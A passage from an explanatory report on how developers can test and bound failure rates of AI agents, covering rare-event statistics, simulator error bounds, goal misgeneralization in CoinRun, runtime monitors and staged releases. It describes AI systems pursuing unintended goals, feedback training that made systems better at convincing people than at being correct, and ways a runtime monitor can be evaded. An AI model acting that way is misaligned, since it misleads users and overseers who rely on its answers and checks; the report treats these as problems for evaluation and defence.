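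Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program, which then vote on each answer. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs and found that shared errors were much more common than they would be if failures were independent. Testers also can't confirm independence when failure rates are very low. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Shared failures would then be about 1,000 times as frequent as if the versions failed independently, yet a 100-year test would probably show none. Independence is also doubtful when one AI agent checks another, especially if both run on the same model, as they did in Anthropic's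 shop.

Butler and Finelli found one favorable case, a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take only 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that testing can justify only "relatively modest" reliability levels.

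Many agents need only modest reliability. A shop that can accept one wrong refund in 10,000 needs about 30,000 test runs without a failure. Even 30 million runs would cost only $300,000 if each simulated run cost a cent. But those runs would bound the failure rate only in the simulator. All 240 light commands passed in Zhan and colleagues' smart-home simulator, which gives an upper bound of 1.25% on the failure rate, but 17.5% of them failed the camera check in the real home.

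### Testing dangerous situations more often

Most ordinary driving gives a tester little information about crashes. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in real use and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. If *I*(*x*) is 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate after *n* tests is

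*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ).

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and a robotaxi crashes in 1% of those cases and never crashes otherwise. Its crash rate is one in a million trips. If half the test trips include a cut-in, each resulting crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A test of 10,000 trips would produce about 50 crashes, and 50 × 0.0002/10,000 gives the correct rate. Ordinary testing would need about 50 million trips to produce as many crashes.

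*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) automated the choice of dangerous situations. Its program trains the simulated cars around the tested one to decide when to make a risky move, such as a sudden lane change. Almost all driving is uneventful, so before training, the program discards moments with no risk of a crash. In one training task, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

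In a basic test on a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in about one in 6 million ordinary runs of 400 meters. With the trained traffic, it crashed in one in 312. After reweighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed, and Feng and colleagues needed an average of 91,000 runs with the trained traffic to reach a precision that required 190 million ordinary runs. Crashes became about 20,000 times as frequent, but the number of runs needed fell only about 2,100-fold, because crashes with very unequal weights give a less precise estimate than the same number of equally weighted crashes. The same trained traffic also worked for a second driving program, and the researchers used the method with a real car surrounded by virtual vehicles on test tracks.

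Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates match, on average, the results from their simulated ordinary traffic, which they built from recordings of real driving. If the simulation has no police officers directing cars by hand, or gets their frequency wrong, reweighting can't correct the error.

The test also has to include every kind of failure often enough. Suppose the robotaxi in the earlier example also crashes once in a million ordinary trips, so its true rate is two in a million. The 5,000 ordinary trips in the test have only a 0.5% chance of including such a crash, so the estimate will almost always be half the true rate. If the test does include one, the crash's large weight will make the estimate about 100 times too high. These errors cancel only when averaged over many repeats of the test, so a developer who runs it once will still get a misleading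 estimate.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Importance sampling needs to produce failures in order to count them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead use the fact that a language model's answers vary. A request may get a safe answer today and still have a 1% chance of getting a harmful one. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a sample of requests, for example 1,000, and estimate the probability that each will produce the behavior.
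2. Select the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of how rare they are.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of requests each have at least a 0.01% chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest 0.1% each have at least a 0.1% chance. Between those points, −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold step, the riskiest request in 100,000 will have about a 2% chance. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, but it holds only far enough into the tail. The forecast can also change considerably with the sample, because ten requests are so few.

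Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. When they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

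Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which was often so small that even an error of a large factor was tiny in absolute terms. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled many answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The total risk depends on more than the worst request, because small chances of failure add up over many requests, as when an attacker keeps trying. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts from 1,000 test requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average. They extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, so extrapolating from thousands of tests to billions of requests remains unchecked. They also drew the test and "deployment" requests from the same source, and they note that real adversaries may adapt.

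### What happens to the count when something changes?

Past runs are direct evidence about the next run only if the failure probability has stayed the same. For example, Waymo could not have found the school-bus fault in its earlier miles, because a later update introduced it.

Counting only the current version's runs is safer but leaves little evidence. If Waymo replaced its software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate. Each version would be replaced before anyone could show that it was as safe as a human driver.

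A new mix of users is easier to handle if the agent is unchanged and the developers recorded results by type of case. As in the earlier example of insurance claims, they can then reweight those results using the importance-sampling formula, with the old mix as *q* and the new one as *P*. However, reweighting can't make up for cases the developers rarely saw. Even if the agent handled all ten rare claims in a sample correctly, its failure rate on them could still be as high as 26%. In a country where such claims are 10% of traffic, that would add 2.6 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

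### Discounting old evidence

Most updates leave much of an agent's behavior unchanged, so discarding all earlier evidence seems wasteful. A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as results come in. One participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes reworking Kalra and Paddock's problem this way. He and his colleagues ask to what extent driving increases the confidence developers already have from their other precautions. Their later work allows for changes in the car or its use.

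A simple version gives each old run a fraction of the weight of a new one. With *m* clean old runs, *n* clean new runs and a weight δ between 0 and 1, the upper bound becomes roughly

3/(*n* + δ*m*),

if all failure rates seemed equally likely at the start. Suppose an agent has 10 million clean runs on its old version and 100,000 on its new one. Ignoring the old runs gives a bound of 30 failures per million, and counting them fully gives 0.3. With δ = 0.1, the bound is 2.7. The result depends mostly on δ, so developers need to justify that number from evidence about the change and fix it before they see what bound it gives.

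One weight for all old runs can also hide the main danger, which is that the update added a new fault. Let *c* be the probability that it did, and *p* the failure rate the fault would cause. If the agent would otherwise not fail, *n* clean runs reduce the probability of the fault to

*c*(1 − *p*)ⁿ / [*c*(1 − *p*)ⁿ + 1 − *c*].

With *c* = 2% and a fault that causes one failure in 1,000 runs, 3,000 clean runs reduce the probability that the fault exists to about 0.1%. If the fault causes one failure in 10 million runs, the same 3,000 runs leave the probability at almost exactly 2%. Tests can therefore quickly rule out faults that often cause failures, but they barely change the developers' initial estimate for faults that rarely do. The participant in the mailing-list discussion likewise warns that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on earlier confidence.

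Developers could estimate *c* from their record of earlier updates, but the rule of three applies there too. After 50 updates without a serious new fault, the upper bound is still about 6% per update. The estimate also depends on the next update resembling the earlier ones, so a record of 50 small repairs is little help in estimating the risk of replacing the agent's underlying model.

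## Can anything be guaranteed about conditions nobody has tested?

Successful tests, however many, support a claim about untested conditions only if something connects those conditions to the tested ones. Several mathematical results provide this connection, but each depends on an assumption that the tests can't check. Developers can also get a guarantee by restricting the agent's conditions or actions, but then they have to trust that the restriction will hold.

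### How much worse can a classifier do on new data?

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier that learns from one set of cases, the source, and then works on another, the target. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from existing users' email and then sorts a new user's. They proved that, apart from an allowance for sampling error,

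target error ≤ source error + ½*d* + λ.

The classifier belongs to some class of possible rules, such as all neural networks of a given design. Any two rules in the class disagree on some fraction of source cases and some fraction of target cases. The largest difference between those two fractions, over all pairs of rules, is half the divergence *d*. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class can achieve.

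Suppose the filter misjudges 2% of existing users' email, ½*d* is 3 percentage points, and λ is 1 point. The filter will then misjudge at most 6% of the new user's email. If λ is 40 points instead, the limit is 45%.

Developers can estimate *d* from unlabeled email, because they can see whether two rules disagree without knowing which is right. To calculate λ, they need the correct answers for the new user's email, but with enough of those answers they could measure the filter's target error directly and would not need the bound.

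The sampling allowance can also be large. It grows with the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how many different patterns its rules can fit. For a simple class with a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 unlabeled emails from each side, the allowance at 95% confidence is more than 50 percentage points. With a million emails from each side, it is still several points. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the formula is more useful as a list of what has to be true than as a way to calculate a failure rate.

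### Two situations that look the same before release

Better algorithms can't remove the need for an assumption about λ. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves this using two situations that give the learner the same data but require opposite answers. Here is a version with refunds.

Suppose a shop's agent learns a cutoff price, approving refunds below it and refusing those above it. Every order in the training data costs an odd number of dollars and should be refused. After release, every order costs an even number of dollars. A cutoff rarely separates a $51 order from a $52 one, so it can barely distinguish the two sets of orders, and *d* is small.

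The training data are equally consistent with a shop that refuses all refunds and a shop that approves refunds on all even-priced orders. In the first shop, one rule is right everywhere, so λ is zero, while in the second λ is close to 100%. Any rule the agent learns will be wrong in one shop wherever it is right in the other, so its error rates in the two shops add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or higher.

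The odd and even prices are artificial, but the theorem covers every learning algorithm and any amount of data, as long as none of the target data have labels. Many methods assume that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. That assumption holds in both shops because no price occurs in both training and use, but it doesn't help. A second theorem shows that a good joint rule (a small λ) isn't enough either if the divergence is large. A small λ and a small divergence together are sufficient.

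The same paper shows that reweighting, which we used in an earlier example to predict how an insurance agent would do in a second country, can backfire. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two learning tasks with the same training data and unlabeled target data. Reweighting the training data to match the target data cuts the error from 100% to nearly zero in one task and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other.

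Even a few labeled target cases improve matters. Ben-David and colleagues analyzed training in which target errors count with weight α and source errors with weight 1 − α. The weighted error differs from the true target error by at most

(1 − α)(½*d* + λ).

In the bad case above, ½*d* + λ is 43 points, so a weight of 0.9 on the target data reduces the possible difference to 4.3 points. But a heavy weight on a small sample makes the estimate noisy. When the researchers tested the idea on classifying the sentiment of texts, intermediate weights did better than using only source data, only target data, or equal weights. This is a reason to start work in a new city or office with a supervised trial, since even a short one produces labels. If labels keep arriving during use, other methods can offer guarantees for data that drift.

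### How small simulator errors add up

A spam filter's decisions don't affect which email arrives next, but an agent's actions affect every later state. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how far a policy's return in a simulator can differ from its real return. It requires the simulator's probabilities for the next state to be nearly right at every step. Let ε be the largest L1 distance between the simulated and real probabilities, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator gets them right, the gap in return is at most

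γε / [2(1 − γ)²],

where γ is the discount. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is 49.5, and the highest possible return is 100. The simulator in this example misplaces at most half a percentage point of probability at each step, and yet the lemma allows nearly half the return to be wrong.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this limit is too pessimistic. The usual proof adds a fresh error at every step until the errors exceed the total probability available. By tracking how much the simulated and real probabilities still overlap, they obtained the lowest limit that is always true:

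1/(1 − γ) − 1/[1 − γ(1 − ε/2)].

The table compares the two limits for ε = 0.01.

| Discount γ | Highest possible return | Original limit | Lowest valid limit | Lowest valid limit, share of highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 33% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 | 83% |

A discount factor γ of 0.9 gives substantial weight to about the next ten steps, and a γ of 0.999 to about the next thousand. A simulator that is accurate enough for a short task can therefore be uninformative about a long one. Errors in the reward matter less. If γ is 0.99 and the simulator's reward is wrong by 0.01 at every step, the return is wrong by at most 1.

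Both limits describe the worst case. To show that a gap of 33.1 can occur, Lobel and Parr used an environment with two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives none. In one version, an agent in the rewarding state stays there forever. In the other, it has a 0.5% chance at each step of moving to the unrewarding state, which it can't leave. If the agent could go back after one step, the same error would reduce its return by only about 0.5. The harm therefore depends much more on whether the agent can recover from a mistake than on the size of the simulator's error.

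Developers usually also train in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy for the simulator can fall short of the best policy for real conditions by up to twice the limit, or about 66 points out of 100 in the middle row.

Knowing ε is harder, because it has to cover every state the policy might reach, including those nobody has visited. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the lemma for simulators that learn from recordings. This version adds a term for the difference between the policy under evaluation and the one that collected the recordings, since a policy that behaves differently will reach states with little data. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better analysis can't close the gap, and that improvements have to come from how developers train the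 simulator.

### What must a robust agent have learned?

Other theorems assume that an agent already copes with changed conditions and establish what it must know. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that such an agent must have learned an approximate causal model. This kind of model predicts what would happen if someone changed part of the environment, as well as which things tend to occur together.

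The proof recovers this model from the agent's choices. Suppose a delivery robot has to choose between a lift and a ramp before it can see whether the lift is working. It scores 1 for the lift if the lift works, 1 for the ramp if it doesn't, and 0 otherwise. An experimenter tells the robot that with probability *q* someone has switched the lift off, and that otherwise nothing has changed. The best policy changes from the lift to the ramp when the total chance of a dead lift reaches 50%. If the robot changes at *q* = 0.375, it must be acting as though the lift is broken 20% of the time on ordinary days, because

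0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Richens and Everitt extended this method to whole networks of causes. They proved that, in nearly all environments, a robot with zero regret under every such change reveals the exact causal model of everything that affects its score. A robot with small regret reveals an approximate model that may leave out weak causes.

The theorem requires low regret under a very large set of changes to every relevant variable, singly and in combination. No finite test can establish that. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred, although the result still applies to agents that achieve low regret without being told. The original proof leaves out tasks in which the agent's actions alter its environment, but *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to them.

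None of this shows how to train a robust agent. Suppose the robot's records show that wet floors and fire alarms occur together. Leaking water may be setting off the alarm, or the alarm may be turning on the sprinklers. If someone disconnects the alarm, the floor will stay dry only in the second case. The robot can't work out which case it is in from more records of the same kind, however much reward it gets for being right. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that training across many environments gives an agent a reason to learn a causal model, but that it can't learn one that its data don't determine.

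Developers who already have a causal model can use the method in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) to calculate how a policy would do under a specified change. The method can also plan when the change is unknown, by tracking the probability of each possible environment. The calculation is only as good as the causal model, though, and someone has to include the change among the possibilities.

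A related theorem shows how little an agent may know about rare events. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that pursue goals made of up to *n* sub-goals and succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. For an event with true probability *P*, the probability encoded in the agent's policy can be wrong by at most

√{2*P*(1 − *P*) / [(*n* − 1)(1 − δ)]}.

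If an agent handles 101 sub-goals and succeeds at least 90% as often as the best one, its estimate of how likely an event is to follow an action can be off by up to 7.5 percentage points when the true probability is 50%. When the true probability is 1%, the estimate can be off by up to 1.5 points, so the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that treats the event as impossible. The proof also assumes that the agent observes the whole state and that the environment's probabilities never change.

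The results in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) require only low average regret and cover agents that observe only part of the state. The paper adds that no theorem of this kind can establish that an agent distinguishes between states if its goals never require it to. A developer therefore can't use these results to infer from good performance in tested conditions that an agent knows about untested ones.

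### CoinRun and the wrong goal

An agent can keep all its skills in new conditions but use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the levels varied but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

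The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the enemies and jumped over the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right, which in training always earned the same reward as going to the coin.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. This differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct. It can be more dangerous than incompetence, since a skilled agent pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage than one that gets stuck.

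Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. Suppose the developers had run 100,000 new levels with the coin at the right and seen no failures. By the rule of three, they could have claimed a failure rate below 0.003%. That claim would have held only for levels with the coin at the right, so they could not have used it to predict how often the agent would fail once the coin moved.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice is wrong, because training never specified whether color or shape mattered. The agent's preference came from its network and learning algorithm, which the developers had not chosen with this question in mind.

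A little variety of the right kind can help a lot. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often in the tests. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that the agent learned to find coins anywhere when training spread them over only the last fifth of the level. A maze agent needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained it to find cheese in one corner, then spread the cheese over a growing area, and it kept using location as a guide until that area was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that training on levels selected by minimax regret can also help. But all these remedies require developers to think of the relevant feature and let it vary. CoinRun already generated a wide variety of levels, which did not help because the coin's position never varied.

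In CoinRun, the reward was exactly what the designers wanted, so a faulty reward can't explain the wrong goal. The evidence from language models is harder to interpret, because they often learn from human ratings or automated checkers, which can be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The report classifies this as goal misspecification, because the feedback rewarded the wrong thing.

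Wang and colleagues' training made a tool-using agent worse at avoiding unsuitable calls. This case is closer to the CoinRun pattern, because calling a tool and helping the user always went together in the agent's practice tasks. But the reward also encouraged tool calls, so we can't tell from this result whether the problem came from the reward or from what the agent generalized from the tasks.

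One proposed remedy is to grade an agent's intermediate steps as well as its final result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematical reasoning and doesn't show whether it would catch an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task. The CoinRun agent illustrates the difficulty, because each of its jumps over an obstacle was a good move even though it was heading for the wrong destination.

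### Guarantees over a stated range of conditions

If developers can't say anything about all possible conditions, they can state a set of conditions and guarantee a result within it. Robust optimization looks for the policy whose worst return over a stated set *U* is as high as possible:

max over π of [min over *e* in *U* of *J*(π, *e*)].

Domain randomization, which maximizes the average, gives no such guarantee.

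Suppose a warehouse robot must be able to stop within 2 meters. Ignoring the delay before it brakes, its stopping distance at speed *v* is *v*²/(2μ*g*), where μ is the floor's coefficient of friction and *g* is gravitational acceleration. If the developers state that μ is at least 0.3, the worst case is μ = 0.3, and the highest safe speed is about 3.4 m/s. Nobody needs to test every floor in the range, because the formula covers them all.

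If someone spills oil and μ falls to 0.1, the robot needs about 6 meters to stop. The guarantee doesn't cover this floor, and it includes no estimate of how badly the robot would do outside the stated range. If the developers extended the range down to 0.1, the robot could go no faster than about 2 m/s, even on a dry floor. The calculation also leaves out slopes, heavy loads and worn brakes. Developers who rely on the guarantee therefore still have to judge whether the stated set of conditions includes everything that matters.

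The stopping distance is easy to guarantee because a short formula describes it. For a neural network that drives from camera images, finding the exact worst case is usually impractical, so developers often rely on an adversary that searches for bad cases. A failed search is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that no worse case exists.

### Handing control to a simpler system

Runtime assurance gives a safety guarantee without requiring anyone to understand the neural network. The network normally controls the system, while a monitor continuously checks whether a simpler fallback controller could still keep the system safe. Just before the fallback would lose that ability, the monitor gives it control. Engineers can verify the fallback because it does much less than the network.

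Suppose the warehouse robot's fallback is to brake hard, and the monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second. With a top speed of 3 m/s and μ = 0.3, the robot needs about 1.5 meters to brake and can travel another 0.3 meters before the next check, so the monitor has to take over when an obstacle is about 1.8 meters away. If the monitor's measurements are right, the robot will not hit a stationary obstacle, whatever the learned policy outputs. The developers can also replace the neural network without repeating the tests of this property, which largely avoids the problem of evidence becoming outdated with each update.

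But the monitor has to detect the obstacle, and its sensor may miss a glass door. A person can also step out from behind a shelf one meter away, when it is too late to brake. The 1.8-meter figure still depends on the friction range the developers stated.

The fallback also has to be safe in the situation where it takes over. Stopping is usually safe in a warehouse aisle, but on a fast road it risks a collision from behind. A fallback that relies on people can be overloaded, as Waymo's was during the San Francisco power cut.

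Software agents can have monitors too. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, built one that tries each tool call on a copy of the agent's world and carries it out only if the result complies with the rules. When it blocks a call, it records the rule responsible. The agent then has to find another way to do its task, because the monitor does not hand control to a second system.

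In the main example, an agent plans medical evacuations for a military unit. It requests the protective medical marking for a helicopter, plans a route across the front line, and edits a text field in the cargo list to mention ammunition. Finally, it orders the helicopter to cross. Each call is acceptable by itself, but a flight under a medical marking must not carry ammunition. To block the last call, the monitor has to track the helicopter's location, keep a record of the earlier request for the marking, and read the cargo description.

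The researchers tested the monitor in two simulated military settings and one civil one. When the monitor combined checks on location, timing and text, no attacks succeeded and it blocked no legitimate calls. When it used only one or two of these checks, a substantial share of the attacks succeeded. In a separate experiment, an agent that ignored the rules broke them in most missions without the monitor and in none with it. After the monitor refused an action, the agent still found a permitted solution in four cases out of five. In the fifth, the task presumably remained undone, and people can also die if an agent does nothing during a medical evacuation.

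These results depend on the rules and on what the monitor can observe. Kekatos and colleagues recognize that protection can fail if the monitor doesn't cover every tool or if someone forges the evidence it reads. They also describe a less obvious fault that can occur when one tool call makes several facts true at once, for example by opening a channel and moving a record. If the monitor counts these as separate moments, it will misapply every time limit in its rules without giving an error message.

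A simple calculation shows what such a design can gain. Suppose a dangerous situation arises in a share *r* of runs, the monitor misses a share *m* of these situations, and the fallback fails in a share *b* of the cases it receives. If every missed situation ends badly, the failure rate is

*r*[*m* + (1 − *m*)*b*].

With *r* = 0.1%, *m* = 1% and *b* = 0.1%, about 11 runs in a million fail. By the rule of three, developers would need about 270,000 clean runs of the whole system to support that figure. To support *m* and *b* separately, they would need about 300 dangerous situations that the monitor detects and 3,000 successful uses of the fallback. They can stage these, but they still have to estimate *r* from ordinary use.

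The saving depends on staging the right dangers. If the test cases include no glass doors, a clean record with 300 obstacles is no evidence about glass. The formula also needs the values of *m* and *b* for the conditions where danger arises. Fog that makes the agent misjudge a distance may also blind the monitor's camera, so *m* can be highest just when the agent most needs help. And a low average *m* doesn't protect against an attacker, who needs only one situation that the monitor always misses.

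## How can preparation keep up when conditions change faster than tests?

A monitor's miss rate, like any other test result, describes performance under the conditions of the test. When those conditions change, developers need time to notice, repair the agent, retest it and release it. The new test is useful only if they finish before conditions change again.

Suppose a payment company changes the tool through which a shop's refund agent sends money:

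| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Staff notice that refunds are failing | 6 |
| Developers repair the agent | 5 |
| Developers test the repaired version | 7 |
| The shop releases it to all customers | 3 |
| Total | 21 |

If the next change comes after 60 days, the shop has a tested, working agent for 39 of them. If it comes after 42 days, the shop has one for 21 days. If changes come every 14 days, the next one arrives during testing, and the shop never has an agent tested for its current conditions.

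Changes rarely arrive on schedule. If they occur at random, once every *L* days on average, and the response takes *C* days, the chance that another change arrives before the developers finish is

1 − e^(−*C*/*L*).

With *C* = 21 and *L* = 42, this is 39%.

Testing for one day instead of seven would save time but provide weaker evidence. At 1,000 runs a day, a week without failures gives an upper bound of 0.04% on the failure rate, while a single day without failures gives 0.3%. Noticing the change sooner saves time without weakening the evidence. In practice, response times vary widely. Nubank spent 4.4 days on each version of its newer agent, while Waymo finished its repair 56 days after the first school-bus failure it knows of.

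### Jamming and counter-jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a well-documented extreme case of rapid change. Humans pilot most of the small drones there, so they illustrate the timing problem more than the behavior of AI agents. Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the US think tank CNA, estimates that the two sides develop new drones and defenses in cycles of two weeks to three months, according to journalist David Axe's article for CEPA, a Washington policy institute. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* quotes another analyst, Nick Reynolds, who puts the learning cycle at six weeks. Both figures are expert judgments. The pace also varies by technology, and CSIS considers the cycle most intense in electronic warfare, where each side jams the other's radio signals.

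For *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. In 2023, small attack drones mainly used two radio bands, at 868 and 915 MHz. By 2025, they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 MHz, and Ukraine and Russia lacked the equipment to jam the whole range along the front. Some drones now trail an optical fiber instead of using radio, so jamming doesn't affect them. A jammer from 2023 may still work as it did in its tests but fail to stop these newer drones.

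In autumn 2025, Russian forces began moving armored vehicles in thick fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones. Ukraine then fitted many drones with thermal cameras, which can see through fog. CEPA reports that Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day in early December and fell to four by the end of the month. The timing suggests that the cameras helped, although other factors could also have slowed the advance.

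Opponents often adapt to the latest repair, so a successful repair can make their next change come sooner. A gradual release can make this worse by giving them an early version to study.

Molloy argues that militaries can't validate counter-drone systems through scripted demonstrations announced months in advance. She recommends tests in which drones attack unexpectedly, from several directions and on changing frequencies. She also cites press reports from February 2026 about a NATO exercise in which a ten-person Ukrainian drone team eliminated two battalions within half a day. An exercise against an opponent with recent experience can reveal weaknesses that would not show up in a test scripted months earlier.

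Some preparation lasts longer because it doesn't depend on a particular threat. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian control links that detect jamming, switch channels automatically and use several receivers. These links have remained very resistant to Russian jamming. Their designers prepared for frequency changes without having to predict which frequency would work, much as a robot with memory can adjust to a floor it hasn't encountered before. The resistance depends partly on the opponent's methods, since Russian forces have been better at drowning out signals with noise than at imitating them.

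Military approval is much slower than these cycles. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) use "lifecycle paradox" for the mismatch between equipment that armies buy over decades and software that has to change in days or hours. Between 2027 and 2029, they want to demonstrate incremental certification, which approves a system in steps as it changes. Rechecking only the changed part would save time, but it could miss a fault in how new and old parts work together, such as Waymo's school-bus error.

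### Running a new version beside the old one

In a shadow deployment, the new version receives a copy of each real request while the old version continues to serve the customer. The developers record what the new version would do, but its actions have no effect. This tests the new version on current requests without exposing customers to its mistakes.

The comparison becomes less useful once the two versions choose different actions. Suppose a customer reports broken headphones. The old agent asks for a photo, while the new one would issue a refund immediately. The customer's next message answers the request for a photo, so it doesn't show how the customer would have reacted to the refund. The developers can still compare individual decisions, but to see how the conversation would continue with the new version, they need to simulate the tools and the customer.

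A canary release provides the missing reactions by giving the new version to a small share of customers, perhaps 1%. A program restores the old version if failures exceed a limit. This rollback can't recover money that the agent has already sent to the wrong person, and it helps only if the old version still works. A fault in the new version should raise only that version's failure rate, but both versions may fail if the payment company has changed its tool.

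### How quickly can a test detect a change?

Developers who run an ordinary significance test every day will eventually get a false alarm, because each new check is another chance for one. Sequential tests allow for repeated checking. A common one, the cumulative sum test, keeps a running score:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ln[*P*(*x*ₜ | worse) / *P*(*x*ₜ | normal)]),

where *x*ₜ is the latest result, success or failure. The test raises an alarm when *S*ₜ passes a threshold. Suppose the normal failure rate is 1% and the developers want to detect a rise to 2%. Each failure adds 0.69 to the score and each success subtracts 0.01, but the score never falls below zero. With a threshold of 5, the test needs about 1,100 requests on average to detect the rise. It gives a false alarm about once in 60,000 requests if nothing has changed.

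The table applies this test to a new version with a 2% failure rate, in a shop that receives 10,000 requests a day and learns of each failure two days later.

| Share of requests sent to the new version | Average days until the alarm | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 | 13 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 31 |
| 100% | 2.1 | 211 |

Releasing to the smallest share causes the fewest extra failures, but the problem takes almost two weeks to detect. With a 10% share, detection takes only a day longer than with a full release, and there are about one-seventh as many extra failures. Without the reporting delay, each release would cause about 11 extra failures before the alarm, whatever its size, so a small share would only slow detection. Small shares therefore help most when failures are reported late.

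Developers can also monitor signs they can measure without knowing the correct answer, such as the share of tool calls that return an error or the mix of requests. These signs appear quickly but can mislead. A holiday rush may change the mix of requests without causing failures, and a new refund policy can make the agent's decisions wrong even when the requests stay the same.

Many projects have few tests for such changes. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites evidence that only 7 to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover qualities such as security, speed and resilience. Most of those are security tests, so even fewer check what happens when a tool times out or changes its format. There is also no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent has been tested enough.

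While developers repair the agent, they can limit what it is allowed to do. Within minutes of the alarm, the shop could start sending every refund that uses the changed tool to a person, so customers would not have to wait for the 12 days of repair and testing. The shop would still need to know which requests the change affects and have enough staff to handle them. Waymo's temporary limits on flooded roads and construction zones show how easily a company can misjudge where to set them.

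### Adaptive conformal inference

Some agents rely on predictions whose accuracy can drift, such as how many days a delivery will take. Conformal inference turns a single prediction into a range. If 90% of past predictions were off by at most two days, a prediction of four days becomes a range of two to six days. The range should contain the true value about 90% of the time if new deliveries resemble the old ones, which they would not during a postal strike.

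Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that adjusts the range after each result. Let α be the target miss rate, here 10%, and α*ₜ* the miss rate the program currently uses to set the width of the range. A lower α*ₜ* gives a wider range. After each prediction,

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*),

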